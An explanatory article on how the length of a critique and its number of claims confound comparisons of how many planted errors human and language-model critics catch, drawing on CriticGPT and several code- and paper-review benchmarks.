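# Critique length and number of claims as confounds when comparing error catch rates

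## What does it mean to say that one critic catches more planted errors than another?

In research on code review, peer review and the oversight of AI systems, a critic is a person or a language model that reads a piece of work and points out what is wrong with it. Researchers often compare critics by planting known errors in the work and counting how many each critic finds. But a critic that lists more alleged problems will find more of the planted errors even if it understands the work no better, and it will usually make more false claims too. Length is then a confound, a second difference between the critics that could produce a result the experimenter would like to attribute to skill.

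Experimenters plant errors because nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with ordinary work. If a critic says nothing about a paragraph, the experimenter cannot tell whether it missed an error or there was none to find. A planted error settles that question for at least one place in the text. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives three further reasons: the people who judge critiques may struggle to check obscure claims, they may miss the same problems the critiques missed, and many pieces of work contain no severe problem. The paper's judges also agreed with one another more often about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about whether it was thorough or petty.

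### One function, three claims

McAleese and colleagues illustrate their method with a short Python function that should return *n* separate empty lists. The original version built each list afresh. Someone then changed the last line:

```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

The new line makes a single list and *n* references to it, so adding an item to one of the lists adds it to all of them. This is a **planted error**, a known flaw that somebody put into the work on purpose so that catches can be counted. Suppose a critic responds with these remarks (the third is an addition to the paper's example):

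1. All *n* entries are the same list, so editing one edits every other.
2. The name `n_lists` is not very descriptive.
3. The function crashes when *n* is zero.

The whole text is the **critique**, and each problem it alleges is a **claim**. Claim 1 catches the planted error. Claim 2 is a **nitpick**, which is true but too minor to be useful. Claim 3 is a **false claim**, because Python returns an empty list when *n* is zero and does not crash. McAleese and colleagues call a false claim a hallucinated bug.

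A critic's result on one function is weak evidence of its ability, so experimenters repeat the test on many functions. If a critic identifies the planted error in 60 functions out of 100, its **catch rate**, also called recall, is 60%. **Per-claim precision** is the share of a critic's claims that are correct, and it needs a stated definition of "correct". In the critique above, it is one in three if only substantial problems count and two in three if nitpicks also count.

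A second critic might write only claim 1. Both critics would then have a catch rate of 100% on this function, but the first has also sent the programmer looking for a crash that cannot happen.

A critic's catch rate can change with its settings. Its **operating point** is its catch rate and false-claim rate at one setting. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes how the team steered the code reviewer for its Codex programming models with different instructions. These ranged from reporting only severe problems it was sure of, which favours precision, to listing everything it could find, which favours recall. The underlying model was the same. The claim that critic A catches more errors than critic B is therefore about A at one setting and B at another.

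### How OpenAI compared its critics in 2024

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings guide further training. If the raters overlook a bug, the training can reward buggy code. To help the raters, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques that quote passages from an answer and comment on each. OpenAI has since moved to other methods. On its alignment blog, it describes CriticGPT as research for simpler tasks that was unsuitable for practical deployment but shaped the later methods.

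The researchers selected answers from ChatGPT's training pipeline in which at least half the lines were Python, and kept the largest block of code from each. Contractors then inserted subtle bugs into the code and wrote an explanation of each bug as if they had just caught it in a code review. The researchers also asked them to check that a language-model critic missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

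A contractor then compared four critiques of the same code, without knowing who or what had written each. The contractor was also given a description of the known bug and rated whether each critique had pointed it out. McAleese and colleagues call this measure critique-bug inclusion, and it is the catch rate defined above. On the same form, the contractor also rated nitpicks, false claims and overall quality. In the evaluation, no contractor rated their own critique.

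The study used two collections of buggy code, and they support different conclusions:

- **Human Inserted Bugs** are the planted ones. They were harder for people to catch and more severe on average, but they did not come from the natural run of a model's mistakes.
- **Human Detected Bugs** are errors that ChatGPT made by itself, in answers which an earlier rater had scored low and for which that rater had pointed out a clear problem. They are more natural, and easier, because a person had already caught each of them once.

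A catch rate on the second collection therefore leaves out every natural bug that the first rater missed, and those may well be the bugs we most want a critic to find. On the first collection, skill at finding bugs that a contractor inserted deliberately may not carry over to finding a model's unintended mistakes.

Contractors from the pool that OpenAI used for training ChatGPT wrote the human critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example, and could run the code and consult manuals. McAleese and colleagues think that some people could surely beat the models, but they claim that this group was representative of the experienced contractors in OpenAI's production work.

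The main result was that both models caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these paid reviewers did. One of the models was ordinary ChatGPT, which was prompted for a critique but had no special training as a critic, so such training cannot explain why both models beat the reviewers. CriticGPT, which had that training, did catch more than ChatGPT.

### The critiques differed in length

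McAleese and colleagues read through the human critiques and found three reasons they did worse. In order of importance, the reviews were shorter, with fewer comments, the reviewers sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard. CriticGPT in its standard configuration highlighted four passages per critique on average, a number the researchers chose using a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. They report that throughout the project the chance of catching a bug rose with the number of claims in a critique, and that the models' critiques contained nitpicks and hallucinated bugs much more often than the human ones.

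The only published average lengths for both model and human critiques describe the training data. In the appendix to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, model critiques of tampered code average 310 tokens and human critiques 126, a ratio of about two and a half to one (a token is a word or a fragment of one).

We can't assume that this ratio holds for the headline result. Dividing the appendix's totals by its averages gives about 7,300 tampered questions, 7,300 human critiques and 21,900 model critiques, or one human critique and three model critiques per question. This matches the training phase, in which each contractor ranked three model critiques alongside a "gold critique" made from their own description of the inserted bug, so the 126-token texts are almost certainly these bug descriptions. The contractors who wrote them had planted the bug themselves and had one thing to report. The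 reviewers in the headline comparison had to search code without knowing what was in it, and their critiques may have been longer or shorter than 126 tokens. The claim that length differed in that comparison rests on the researchers' own reading of the critiques, which is decent evidence but doesn't include a measurement.

The headline result is still true. A contractor who received a critique from either model was more likely to learn about the planted bug than one who received a colleague's review, and for some purposes that is all one needs to know. But the result doesn't show that the models are better at recognising bugs, because a reviewer who stopped after one or two comments might have held back several suspicions that a model would have written down.

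OpenAI's public announcement of the work, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), acknowledges a trade-off between hallucinations and the number of bugs detected, and says that the search procedure lets the team choose how to balance the two.

### Catch rates without precision in 2026

Two years later, researchers still publish comparisons that rely on the catch rate alone. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared three packaged systems for reviewing scientific papers with a baseline in which a single prompt asks a language model to list every problem in a paper. The first system, OpenAIReview, is an open-source program from a University of Chicago lab, not from OpenAI. It goes through a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary. The others are 'coarse, an open-source reviewer made of several cooperating agents, and Reviewer3,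 a commercial product whose internal workings are not public.

The researchers took 74 papers from arXiv, a public archive of research papers, in eight subject areas ranging from econometrics to genomics. A language model proposed four kinds of errors: altered symbols or numbers in equations, false claims, broken reasoning in proofs, and faulty experimental design or analysis. A second model discarded proposals that looked like typing mistakes or were not errors, which left 3,365 planted errors. One of the researchers checked 40 of these by hand and judged 33 valid, 2 not errors and 5 ambiguous, so some of the planted errors may not be real errors.

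A comment counted as a catch only if the passage it quoted overlapped closely with the altered text and a language-model judge found that the comment's explanation identified the planted error. The second condition matters because a critic should get no credit for criticizing the right sentence for the wrong reason.

The expensive models ran on a subset of 24 papers, with these catch rates:

| System | With GPT-5.5 | With DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
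|---|---|---|
| OpenAIReview | 71.6% | 55.8% |
| Single prompt | 59.8% | 31.0% |
| 'coarse | not run | 20.7% |

Reviewer3, which does not let the user choose a model, caught 26.5% of the planted errors. OpenAIReview's catch rate rose to 83.3% when the catches from all six language models in the study were pooled. Pooling also increases the total number of comments, both true and false, but the catch rate does not reflect that increase.

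The systems wrote very different amounts. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of a packaged system over a single prompt is that it yields more comments, and they cite 19 per paper for OpenAIReview against 3.7 for the single prompt. Those figures overstate the contrast because they come from different language models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When both used GPT-5.5, they averaged 22.2 and 7.3 comments on the weaker papers in a separate set of conference submissions, which is still a threefold difference. On the corrupted papers, the gain in catch rate was about 12 points.

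The researchers similarly explain the low scores of Reviewer3 and 'coarse by saying that both systems pick out five to ten high-priority comments instead of listing everything. The error generator ran 222 times, once for each combination of paper and error family, and planted an average of about 15 errors per corrupted copy. A reviewer that stops at ten comments cannot catch all 15 unless some comments cover more than one error. This explanation fits Reviewer3 better than it fits 'coarse. When 'coarse and OpenAIReview both ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 'coarse averaged 19.3 comments on the weaker conference papers and OpenAIReview averaged 14.0. If 'coarse wrote about as many comments on the corrupted papers, its low catch rate has some cause other than brevity.

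Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the benchmark does not directly assess precision. A comment on an unaltered passage may describe a real flaw in the original paper or a flaw that does not exist, and only an expert reader could tell which. Their only indirect evidence on precision comes from a public website running OpenAIReview, where users voted on individual comments. Likes outnumbered dislikes by 1.44 to 1, but users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw. A language model sorted the 283 disliked comments by probable cause and labeled 38.5% as false positives and 17.3% as trivial nitpicks.

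## Why does a longer list of claims catch more errors even when the critic knows no more?

Suppose a program has one planted error, and each claim a critic makes about the program has the same probability *p* of naming that error, independent of the other claims. Here *p* represents what the critic knows. If *p* stays fixed while the number of claims grows, any gain in the catch rate comes from the extra claims alone.

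One claim misses the error with probability 1 − *p*. Two claims both miss it with probability (1 − *p*)², and *k* claims all miss it with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The critic catches the error unless every claim misses, which gives:

`catch rate = 1 − (1 − p)^k`

Suppose each claim is false with probability *q*. A critique of *k* claims then contains *kq* false claims on average, and at least one with probability `1 − (1 − q)^k`. The probabilities *p* and *q* needn't add up to one, because a claim can also be a nitpick or describe a real flaw that nobody planted.

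Researchers who test language models on mathematics and programming problems use the same formula for pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) points out that pass@k depends only on the chance of a correct attempt, so it does not measure how the wrong attempts are spread over competing answers. Likewise, the formula for the catch rate does not include *q*.

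### Two imaginary critics

Suppose each claim from critic A has probability *p* = 0.15 of naming the error and probability *q* = 0.5 of being false. For critic B, *p* = 0.20 and *q* = 0.4, so B is better on both counts.

| | A, 2 claims | A, 6 claims | B, 3 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching the planted error | 28% | 62% | 49% |
| Average number of false claims | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Chance of at least one false claim | 75% | 98% | 78% |

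An experimenter who saw only the top row, where A makes six claims, would call A the better critic by 13 points. With two claims, A would look much worse than B, even though A's knowledge is the same in both cases.

A needs only about 1.4 times as many claims as B to match B's catch rate, so it falls just short of B's 49% with four claims and passes it with five. Writing three times as many claims can make up for a much larger difference in skill. It lets a critic whose claims each have a 15% chance of naming the error match a rival whose claims each have a 39% chance. The comparison of OpenAIReview with a single prompt showed that a threefold difference in length is realistic.

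Each additional claim raises the catch rate by less. A's first claim adds 15 points and its sixth adds fewer than 7, because by then an earlier claim has often caught the error already. But the sixth claim is just as likely to be false as the first, so the number of false claims per additional error caught rises from 3.3 for the first claim to 7.5 for the sixth.

### What blind guessing would catch

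A critic with no knowledge would still catch some errors by chance. Suppose a program has *L* lines, one of which contains the planted error, and the critic attaches its claims to *k* different lines at random. It picks the line with the error with probability *k*/*L*. In a 50-line program, that probability is 4% with two claims and 12% with six. Each additional claim adds 2 percentage points because the critic never picks the same line twice, so a critic that comments on all 50 lines always includes the one with the error.

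If there are *m* planted errors, each of them still has a *k*/*L* chance of being hit. The expected catch rate therefore stays at *k*/*L*, while the expected number of hits rises to *mk*/*L*. The chance of hitting at least one error is larger:

`1 − C(L − m, k) / C(L, k)`

where `C(n, k)` is the number of ways to choose *k* lines out of *n*. With three errors in the 50-line program, six guesses hit at least one of them 32% of the time. An experimenter who plants several errors and counts a critique as a success if it finds any of them is thus much kinder to guessing than one who reports the share found.

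These figures apply when claims are scored only on location. Nguyen and colleagues also required a comment to explain what was wrong, which a random guesser would rarely do. The baseline also rises if claims may quote long passages, since a claim that quotes five lines covers as many lines as five one-line guesses.

For this reason, benchmarks that score location usually fix the number of guesses, or at least state it. *FLAWS* (2025), a collection of 713 scientific papers with planted errors, allows a language model to name ten candidate passages, and the leading models identified at most 39.1% of the errors. In a paper with 200 such passages, ten random picks would include the right one 5% of the time, so the models probably did much better than chance. But the 39.1% is not comparable with the catch rate of a critic that named three passages, because the models could name ten.

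### When claims are not independent

The 62% in the table assumes, for convenience, that A's six claims are independent, but claims in real critiques overlap more or less than this. If all six were the same remark reworded, they would catch the error 15% of the time, no more than a single claim. If no two could ever name the same error, the six chances would add up to 90%.

Near-duplicate claims lower the catch rate. If A's claims were three pairs of duplicates, they would count as only three claims, and A's catch rate would be 39%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), which studies repeated attempts at a problem rather than critiques, calls the loss from dependent samples a "correlation tax".

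Critics also tend to put their best claims first. Suppose A's six claims have chances of 30%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 8% and 7% of catching the error, which still average 15%. The full list then catches the error 63% of the time, almost the same as before, but the first three claims account for 52 percentage points and the last three add only 11. The last three would have added 24 if all six had equal chances. A critic asked to write more will usually add claims from lower on such a list, where a larger share are probably also false.

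Some errors are also much harder to catch than others. Suppose each of A's claims has a 0.30 probability of naming any given planted error in the easier half, and A can never recognise errors in the other half. The average probability per claim is still 0.15, but six claims now catch 44% of the errors instead of 62%, and A can never catch more than 50%, however many claims it makes.

Studies of repeated attempts have analyzed this case. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the chance that every attempt at a given problem fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over many problems can fall much more slowly if enough of them have a success chance close to zero. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) describes the spread of difficulty with a Beta distribution, a two-parameter family of curves on the interval from 0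 to 1.

We can apply the same idea to critic A with a Beta distribution with parameters 0.3 and 1.7, which has a mean of 0.15 and gives most errors a near-zero chance of being caught by any one claim. Six claims then catch about 40% of the errors. For long lists, the share of missed errors shrinks roughly in proportion to *k*^−0.3. *When More Sampling Hurts* gives a rule for such curves, by which halving the misses takes about ten times as many claims. If all errors were equally hard to catch, about four more claims would halve the misses.

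So the simple formula probably overstates how well a long list catches errors, especially when extrapolated to twenty or thirty claims. It is more accurate for short critiques, where most of the gain occurs.

### CriticGPT's hallucinations and catches

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* reports that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug, as the formula would lead us to expect, and McAleese and colleagues call this unsurprising. They also found that models that hallucinated bugs more often were more likely to catch real ones, in both of the study's collections of buggy code.

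If critics differ only in *k*, the ones with longer lists will have both more false claims and a higher catch rate. The same would happen if critics differed in how sure they must be before writing down a suspicion. OpenAI's observation doesn't show which explanation is right, and the critics it covers also differed in size and training.

A cautious critic can look less capable than it is. On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, CriticGPT without its search procedure sometimes wrote less comprehensive critiques than ordinary ChatGPT, despite its special training. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to the trained critic being more conservative, with higher precision and lower recall, and partly to its being trained with less computing power. When they compared it with a version of ChatGPT whose training was closer in scale, the trained critic had higher precision and recall. A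 longer list alone would not normally raise both, so the training seems to have improved the claims themselves.

### Do tools that comment more catch more?

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports comment counts alongside catch rates, which allows a more direct check. It uses 1,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from 12 open-source Python projects. Half contain issues that human reviewers raised and developers then fixed, with an average of 1.9 per request. The other half have no known issues. None of the issues were planted. A language model judged whether a tool's comments identified the known issues. Any comment that matched none of them counted as a false positive, even if it was right about something the human reviewers had missed.

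The researchers ran each of five tools with two or three general-purpose language models, and the table shows each tool's average across those models. Code-Reviewer and Llama-Reviewer are older systems that use their own specially trained models.

| Tool | Comments per pull request | False positives per pull request | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-Review | 1.49 | 1.26 | 24.1% |
| LLM-Review | 2.09 | 1.90 | 20.4% |
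| SWR-Agent | 2.18 | 1.98 | 20.9% |
| Code-Reviewer | 2.55 | 2.44 | 11.4% |
| CR-Agent | 2.75 | 2.58 | 18.1% |
| Llama-Reviewer | 4.91 | 4.70 | 23.1% |
| Hybrid-Review | 6.41 | 6.18 | 20.0% |

Tools that wrote more comments did not tend to catch more errors. PR-Review wrote the fewest comments and caught the most, while Hybrid-Review wrote four times as many and caught less. The rank correlation between comments and catches is about −0.4, but seven tools are too few for this to be real evidence of a relationship in either direction.

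When the tool stays the same and only the language model inside it changes, however, the model that writes more comments usually catches more issues. This was true in 11 of the 13 pairs from the five tools that ran with several models. Zeng and colleagues then ran PR-Review with 16 models, and the rank correlation between comments written and issues caught was about 0.74. GPT-5 wrote the most comments, 2.3 per request, and caught the most issues, 36%. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the fewest, 0.8, and caught 14%. Some of this is surely skill, because a model that recognises more problems has more to write about. There are also exceptions, such as the small model Qwen-2.5-7B, which wrote nearly as many comments as GPT-4o (1.80 against 1.86) but caught 17% of the issues to GPT-4o's 28%.

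The tools differ in how they prompt the model and in what material they provide, and both can change *p*. LLM-Review gives the language model a simple prompt with the proposed changes. Hybrid-Review adds the output of static analysis tools, which scan code for suspicious patterns without running it. This tripled the number of comments but left the average catch rate unchanged. Most of the extra comments had almost no chance of naming a known issue, so they added length but few catches. For functional issues, which affect what the program does, the average catch rate rose from 25% to 31%.

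SWR-Bench also shows a catch rate falling when the number of errors grows but the list stays short. PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 38% of the issues in pull requests that had one, 24% in those that had two and 9% in those that had five or more. The published precision and catch rates imply that it wrote about 1.3 comments on requests with a single issue and only about 1.5 on those with five or more. Random guessing would have found the same share in both cases, whereas the tool's share fell. An obvious reason is that it wrote nearly the same number of comments each time, although requests with many issues may also have contained harder ones. Catch rates from heavily corrupted work therefore can't be compared directly with those from work with a single planted error, even for the same critic.

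### Merging several reviews

Running a review tool several times and combining the results can catch more errors than a single run. Zeng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash review each pull request ten times, then merge the ten reviews into one, dropping the points it classified as invalid. The catch rate rose from 13.9% to 30.4%.

This is a large gain, but ten independent reviews with every catch preserved would have reached 78%. The merging step may have thrown away some good comments. Unequal difficulty must also play a part. In a separate test, the researchers ran one model five times and found that only 27 known issues turned up in all five runs. They took this as a sign that detection is unstable, which it is, but 27 is still too many for errors of equal difficulty. The benchmark has about 950 known issues, and a model with a 36% chance of catching each one per run, the highest single-review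 rate in the study, would catch only about six of them in all five runs, so some issues must be easy enough to turn up nearly every time.

Zeng and colleagues also report a score that combines the catch rate with per-claim precision, from which we can calculate how many comments the merged reviews contained. Precision was about 17% both before and after merging, so the merged reviews must have contained about 1.7 comments per request, compared with 0.8 for a single review. The number of comments and the number of catches both roughly doubled. The merged review is better for someone who wants more catches, but its individual comments were no more likely to be right.

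### Ranked claims in CRBugBench

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) has each critic rank its claims by severity and reports the catch rate for the top one, three, five and ten. These rates show how much the later claims add, which the averages in SWR-Bench do not. The paper's benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 public review tasks from 98 open-source projects, each built around one bug that developers later confirmed and fixed. Because each task has one known bug, the benchmark is close to the situation the formula describes.

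The researchers chose half of the bugs from problems that human reviewers had caught before the code went in. On that half, five of the ten models they tested had these results:

| Model | Claims per review | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.76 | 48.3% | 71.2% | 79.6% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.71 | 45.6% | 65.9% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.72 | 43.5% | 61.9% | 65.6% | 66.6% |
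| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.65 | 47.8% | 62.5% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.58 | 33.0% | 41.2% | 43.0% | 43.8% |

Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 have almost the same catch rate on the top claim alone. Over the top ten, Opus 5 leads by 20 points, but it also wrote more than twice as many claims. Length probably explains much of that gap, but not all of it, because Opus 5 also leads by nearly 9 points over the top three. Length also doesn't explain why Haiku 4.5's catch rate was 22 points lower than Sonnet 5's, since the two wrote about the same number of claims.

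Later claims catch fewer additional bugs, as expected from a ranked list. For Opus 5, the second and third claims add about 11 percentage points each to the catch rate, the fourth and fifth about 4 each, and all later claims about 6 in total. If every claim had been as good as the first and independent of the others, the top three would have caught 86% of the bugs instead of 71%. Part of the decline in the table occurs because many reviews end before the fifth or tenth claim.

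The most useful experiment here changed only the prompt. Yang and colleagues replaced the default prompt, which told the models to report only important findings, with one that encouraged comprehensive reviews. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 2.7 claims per review to 3.9, and the catch rate over its top ten claims rose from 66.6% to 74.2%. The catch rate for its top claim alone rose by less than 2 points. The model had apparently been leaving out correct claims, much as the human reviewers in OpenAI's study may have done.

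We can also use this experiment to test the formula. The shorter reviews fit a *p* of about 0.33 per claim, and at that rate 3.9 claims should catch 79% of the bugs. The actual gain was about three fifths of the predicted gain. For Opus 5, which was already writing long reviews, the new prompt added 3.5 claims per review but raised the catch rate by only 1.2 points, compared with the almost 10 predicted by the formula. CRBugBench does not count false claims, so we cannot tell how many of those extra claims would have wasted a programmer's time.

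The researchers also had an agent merge five separate reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol. The merged reviews reached a catch rate of 72.4%, with 3.4 claims in the final text, and cost $8.07 per task. A single review using the prompt for comprehensive reviews, which asks for a longer list, caught slightly more of these bugs and cost $1.36.

### Longer lists that catch nothing more

All of this assumes that an additional claim has a real chance of naming the error. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026; a different Yang) shows how easily that assumption can fail. Yang gave six language models 123 short passages from student essays, each with three to seven language errors, and varied one sentence in the prompt. In one version the sentence overstated the number of errors by two, and in another it understated it by two. The four GPT and Claude models reported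 between 3.3 and 3.7 more errors when given the higher number, nearly the full difference of four. The counts from the two Gemini models barely changed.

In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one of them when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt said there were six errors, it repeated that correction and added five more claims, four of them about nonexistent spaces before punctuation. It found none of the three errors it had missed. For the five added claims, *p* was zero and *q* was one. This is only one passage, and Yang chose it because it shows the failure so clearly, but it shows that a critic under pressure to write more does not always have more real errors to report.

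The number of claims can also fall while the catch rate rises. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 180 errors in copies of 15 machine-learning papers and had GPT-5.5 review them, once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with 978 lines of instructions. The catch rate rose from 63.9% to 81.1%. On clean copies of the same papers, the number of definite problems the model alleged fell from 131 to 69. The list of alleged problems probably got shorter on the corrupted copies too, but we don't know that.

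The long instructions told the model to check citations, mathematics, numbers and general issues, and the planted errors came from the same four categories. The catch rate for citation errors doubled, from 29% to 58%. In the formula, *p* rose more than enough to offset the smaller *k*. It is unclear how far that improvement would extend to errors outside the four categories. The improvement was uneven even among papers of the same design. On 15 astrophysics papers, the same change of prompt raised GPT-5.5's catch rate by less than one point.

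## What counts as one claim, and when is a claim false?

To correct a catch rate for length, an experimenter has to measure *k*, the number of claims a critic makes, and *q*, the chance that a claim is false. The experimenter therefore has to decide where one claim ends and the next begins, and then judge whether each is false. The same critique can get very different scores depending on these decisions.

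### Counting the claims in one critique

The appendix to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* includes a critique of a Python function that should open files only inside a folder called `/safedir`. The function merely checks that the file's path begins with that text. In paraphrase, CriticGPT remarked that:

1. The check is insecure, because an attacker could get past it with a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) or a folder with a similar name.
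2. Opening the file in read mode ignores users who need to write, and opening files without a specific mode could create vulnerabilities.
3. Printing the error message could expose internal details, and catching every kind of exception could cause undefined behaviour or security risks.
4. These issues must be addressed.

This critique has four comments, but only three criticise a passage, since the last one alleges nothing. Those three make about six separate allegations, though the count is debatable because the symbolic link and the similar folder name could be two flaws or two ways to exploit one.

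Tokens are easier to count than claims and give a fair idea of reading time, but token counts also rise with wordiness. In CriticGPT's training data, one in twenty of the contractors' bug descriptions ran past 284 tokens, more than twice the average, but a description twice as long need not cover twice as many bugs.

### Splitting text into single statements

Researchers who check facts in long texts have studied the same problem. FActScore, a measure that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to split each sentence into **atomic claims**, statements that can each be checked separately. For example, a sentence calling Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic contains four atomic claims, one about his nationality and three about his occupations. The score is the share of atomic claims that a source such as Wikipedia supports.

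In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tested how much the method of splitting a text into claims matters. They took biographies of 500 people written by each of 12 language models and split each one in several ways. Depending on the method, they got an average of 20.0 to 42.3 claims per biography, counting only claims that the biography's own sentences supported. The FActScore of the same biographies also changed with the method.

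Some of this variation comes from splitting mistakes. One method turned a mention of civil rights into the statement "Rights are civil", which an encyclopedia is unlikely to confirm, so the biography's score drops for a claim it never made. Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any statement that the original sentence does not support. A good splitter loses few statements this way. Their finest-grained method lost an average of 1.2 out of 43.5.

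Critiques show a similar spread. *Peerify* (2026) compares models that extract claims from peer reviews, scoring them all against the same reference list. One model produced 739 claims, another 923 and a third 2,464. The published scores imply a precision of between 0.87 and 0.89 for all three, so errors don't explain why the third list was so much longer. Many of its extra claims probably restated the same points in smaller pieces. A count of claims per critique therefore means little unless we know who or what split the text, and a fair comparison has to use the same splitter for both critics.

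Splitting claims too finely can make them hard to verify or understand. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes how a fixed template of six questions (who, what, when, where, why and how) breaks short claims into fragments too vague to verify. Splitting each claim into as many facts as it contains avoids this, but very small facts can still lose necessary context. For example, "The link points outside the folder" is useless to a programmer who doesn't know which link or why it matters.

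Splitting claims finely also lowers measured precision if the reference list is coarser, because a valid small claim may not match any of the larger ones on the list. *PaperTrail* (2026), which extracts claims from scholarly papers, reports that its precision scores are probably too low for this reason. For critiques, a sensible unit is one alleged problem, together with its location and the reason it is a problem. This unit is larger than an atomic claim and smaller than a comment.

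### The same complaints written differently

Suppose a critic has three complaints about a program. One correctly names the planted error and the other two are false. The critic catches the error however it arranges them, but its precision per comment depends on the arrangement:

| How the critic writes | Comments | Comments scored as correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complaint per comment | 3 | 1 | 33% |
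| All three in one comment | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| The true complaint three times, each false one once | 5 | 3 | 60% |

The 100% figure depends on counting a whole comment as correct if one complaint in it is correct. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) uses this rule, counting a comment as valid if it contains at least one valid issue or suggestion, and separately records whether developers addressed all of the items in the comment or only some. That suits a study of what developers do with comments, but a critic scored this way could make any number of false claims in a comment without penalty, as long as one claim was true. Merging complaints also defeats a claim budget (a fixed number of claims that every critic may make) if the budget counts comments, since five comments can contain fifteen complaints.

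Repetition inflates precision in the same way. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could earn a perfect factual score by stating ten times that he is human. It also found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text could score over 80% without conveying any substantial knowledge.

To fix this, they select statements before checking them. No selected statement may imply another, which removes repetitions. They also give a statement more weight the less probable it is given trivial truths, such as that the person exists, so obvious statements count for little.

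The weighting also helps against a critic that alleges contradictory errors. Suppose a critic can't tell whether a loop runs one time too many or one too few, so it alleges both. One of the two allegations may well be right. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a text that claims a coin lands both heads and tails. The text gets 50% under ordinary scoring. Their method keeps the combined statement, which is more informative than its parts, and gives it zero.

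A vague claim is even worse. "This function may mishandle unusual inputs" could describe most planted bugs, and a lenient judge might accept it every time. A critic that made only this claim about each program would then have a catch rate near 100%, and correcting for the number of claims would not reveal the problem.

### Rules for crediting a catch

Experimenters can limit these effects by fixing strict matching rules before scoring. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares AI reviews with 1,962 concerns raised by human reviewers about instruction files for coding agents. Two human judges worked independently, and to mark a concern as covered, a judge had to copy out an unbroken passage of the AI review that raised the same concern in the same direction. A remark that instructions are too long would not match a complaint that they are too short, and a remark about "possible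 problems" would give the judge nothing suitable to quote.

Automatic rules are cheaper but have more gaps. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, five in each, and scored every finding against every error in that piece:

- 3 points for citing the exact line, or 1 point for a line within five of it
- up to 4 points for using keywords from the error's record
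- 1 point for giving the right type of error, out of five types

Each finding counts only toward the error for which it scores highest, and only if that score is at least 2. A review can get credit for each error only once. So a comment that covers several errors can catch only one of them, and repeating a complaint adds no credit.

Matching the exact line earns 3 points on its own, so a finding can get credit without identifying the error, as Song acknowledges. A finding four lines away also reaches 2 points if it has the right type, even if it describes something else. The rule may also have missed real catches, because the keywords were in Korean and some of the reviews were in English. Nobody checked the matches by hand.

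Giving one credit per finding can also undercount the errors caught when a comment correctly explains two planted errors that share a cause. Splitting the comment into claims before matching solves this.

Some studies credit a critic for flagging faulty work even if it gives the wrong reason. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) studied a system in which one company's language model audits work by another company's model. In one reading of 110 defective programs, the auditor reported a problem in 9, but it described the actual failure in only 5 to 7 of those, depending on how two raters' verdicts are combined.

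### Claims that match no known error

A claim that matches no planted error may be false, a nitpick, or a correct description of a flaw that nobody planted. Song counted all three as false positives, and SWR-Bench similarly counted comments that matched no known issue. This convention makes precision fall with length even when every claim is true. If a program has one known error and each error earns credit once, the measured precision of a critic that makes *k* claims is at most 1/*k*. Claude Opus 5 averaged 5.76 claims per review in CRBugBench, which has one known bug per task, so its precision under this rule could not exceed about 17%.

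*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of code review, does not report precision because treating unmatched comments as false would be misleading. That is reasonable, but it means readers can't tell how much noise came with each critic's catches.

Another option is to extend the list of known flaws. *AACR-Bench* (2026) adds review comments that language models wrote and annotators verified. Only 11 of these comments came from three models, while a significant portion came from just one. With so little overlap between models, the list is probably still incomplete, and another model would likely add to it.

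Experts can also judge the comments directly, though their answers depend on what they see. For *CodeReviewBench* (2026), annotators assessed 150 comments from 11 review tools and saw all the code changes, including those made after each comment. They gave 36 comments an unqualified "yes" for identifying a real issue. The researchers then added 55 comments rated "partial" because the annotators' explanations attributed that rating to a later change, which raised the share that identified real issues from 24% to 61%. The adjustment makes sense, since a comment can be correct even if someone fixed the problem afterwards, but it accounts for more than half of the comments counted as identifying real issues.

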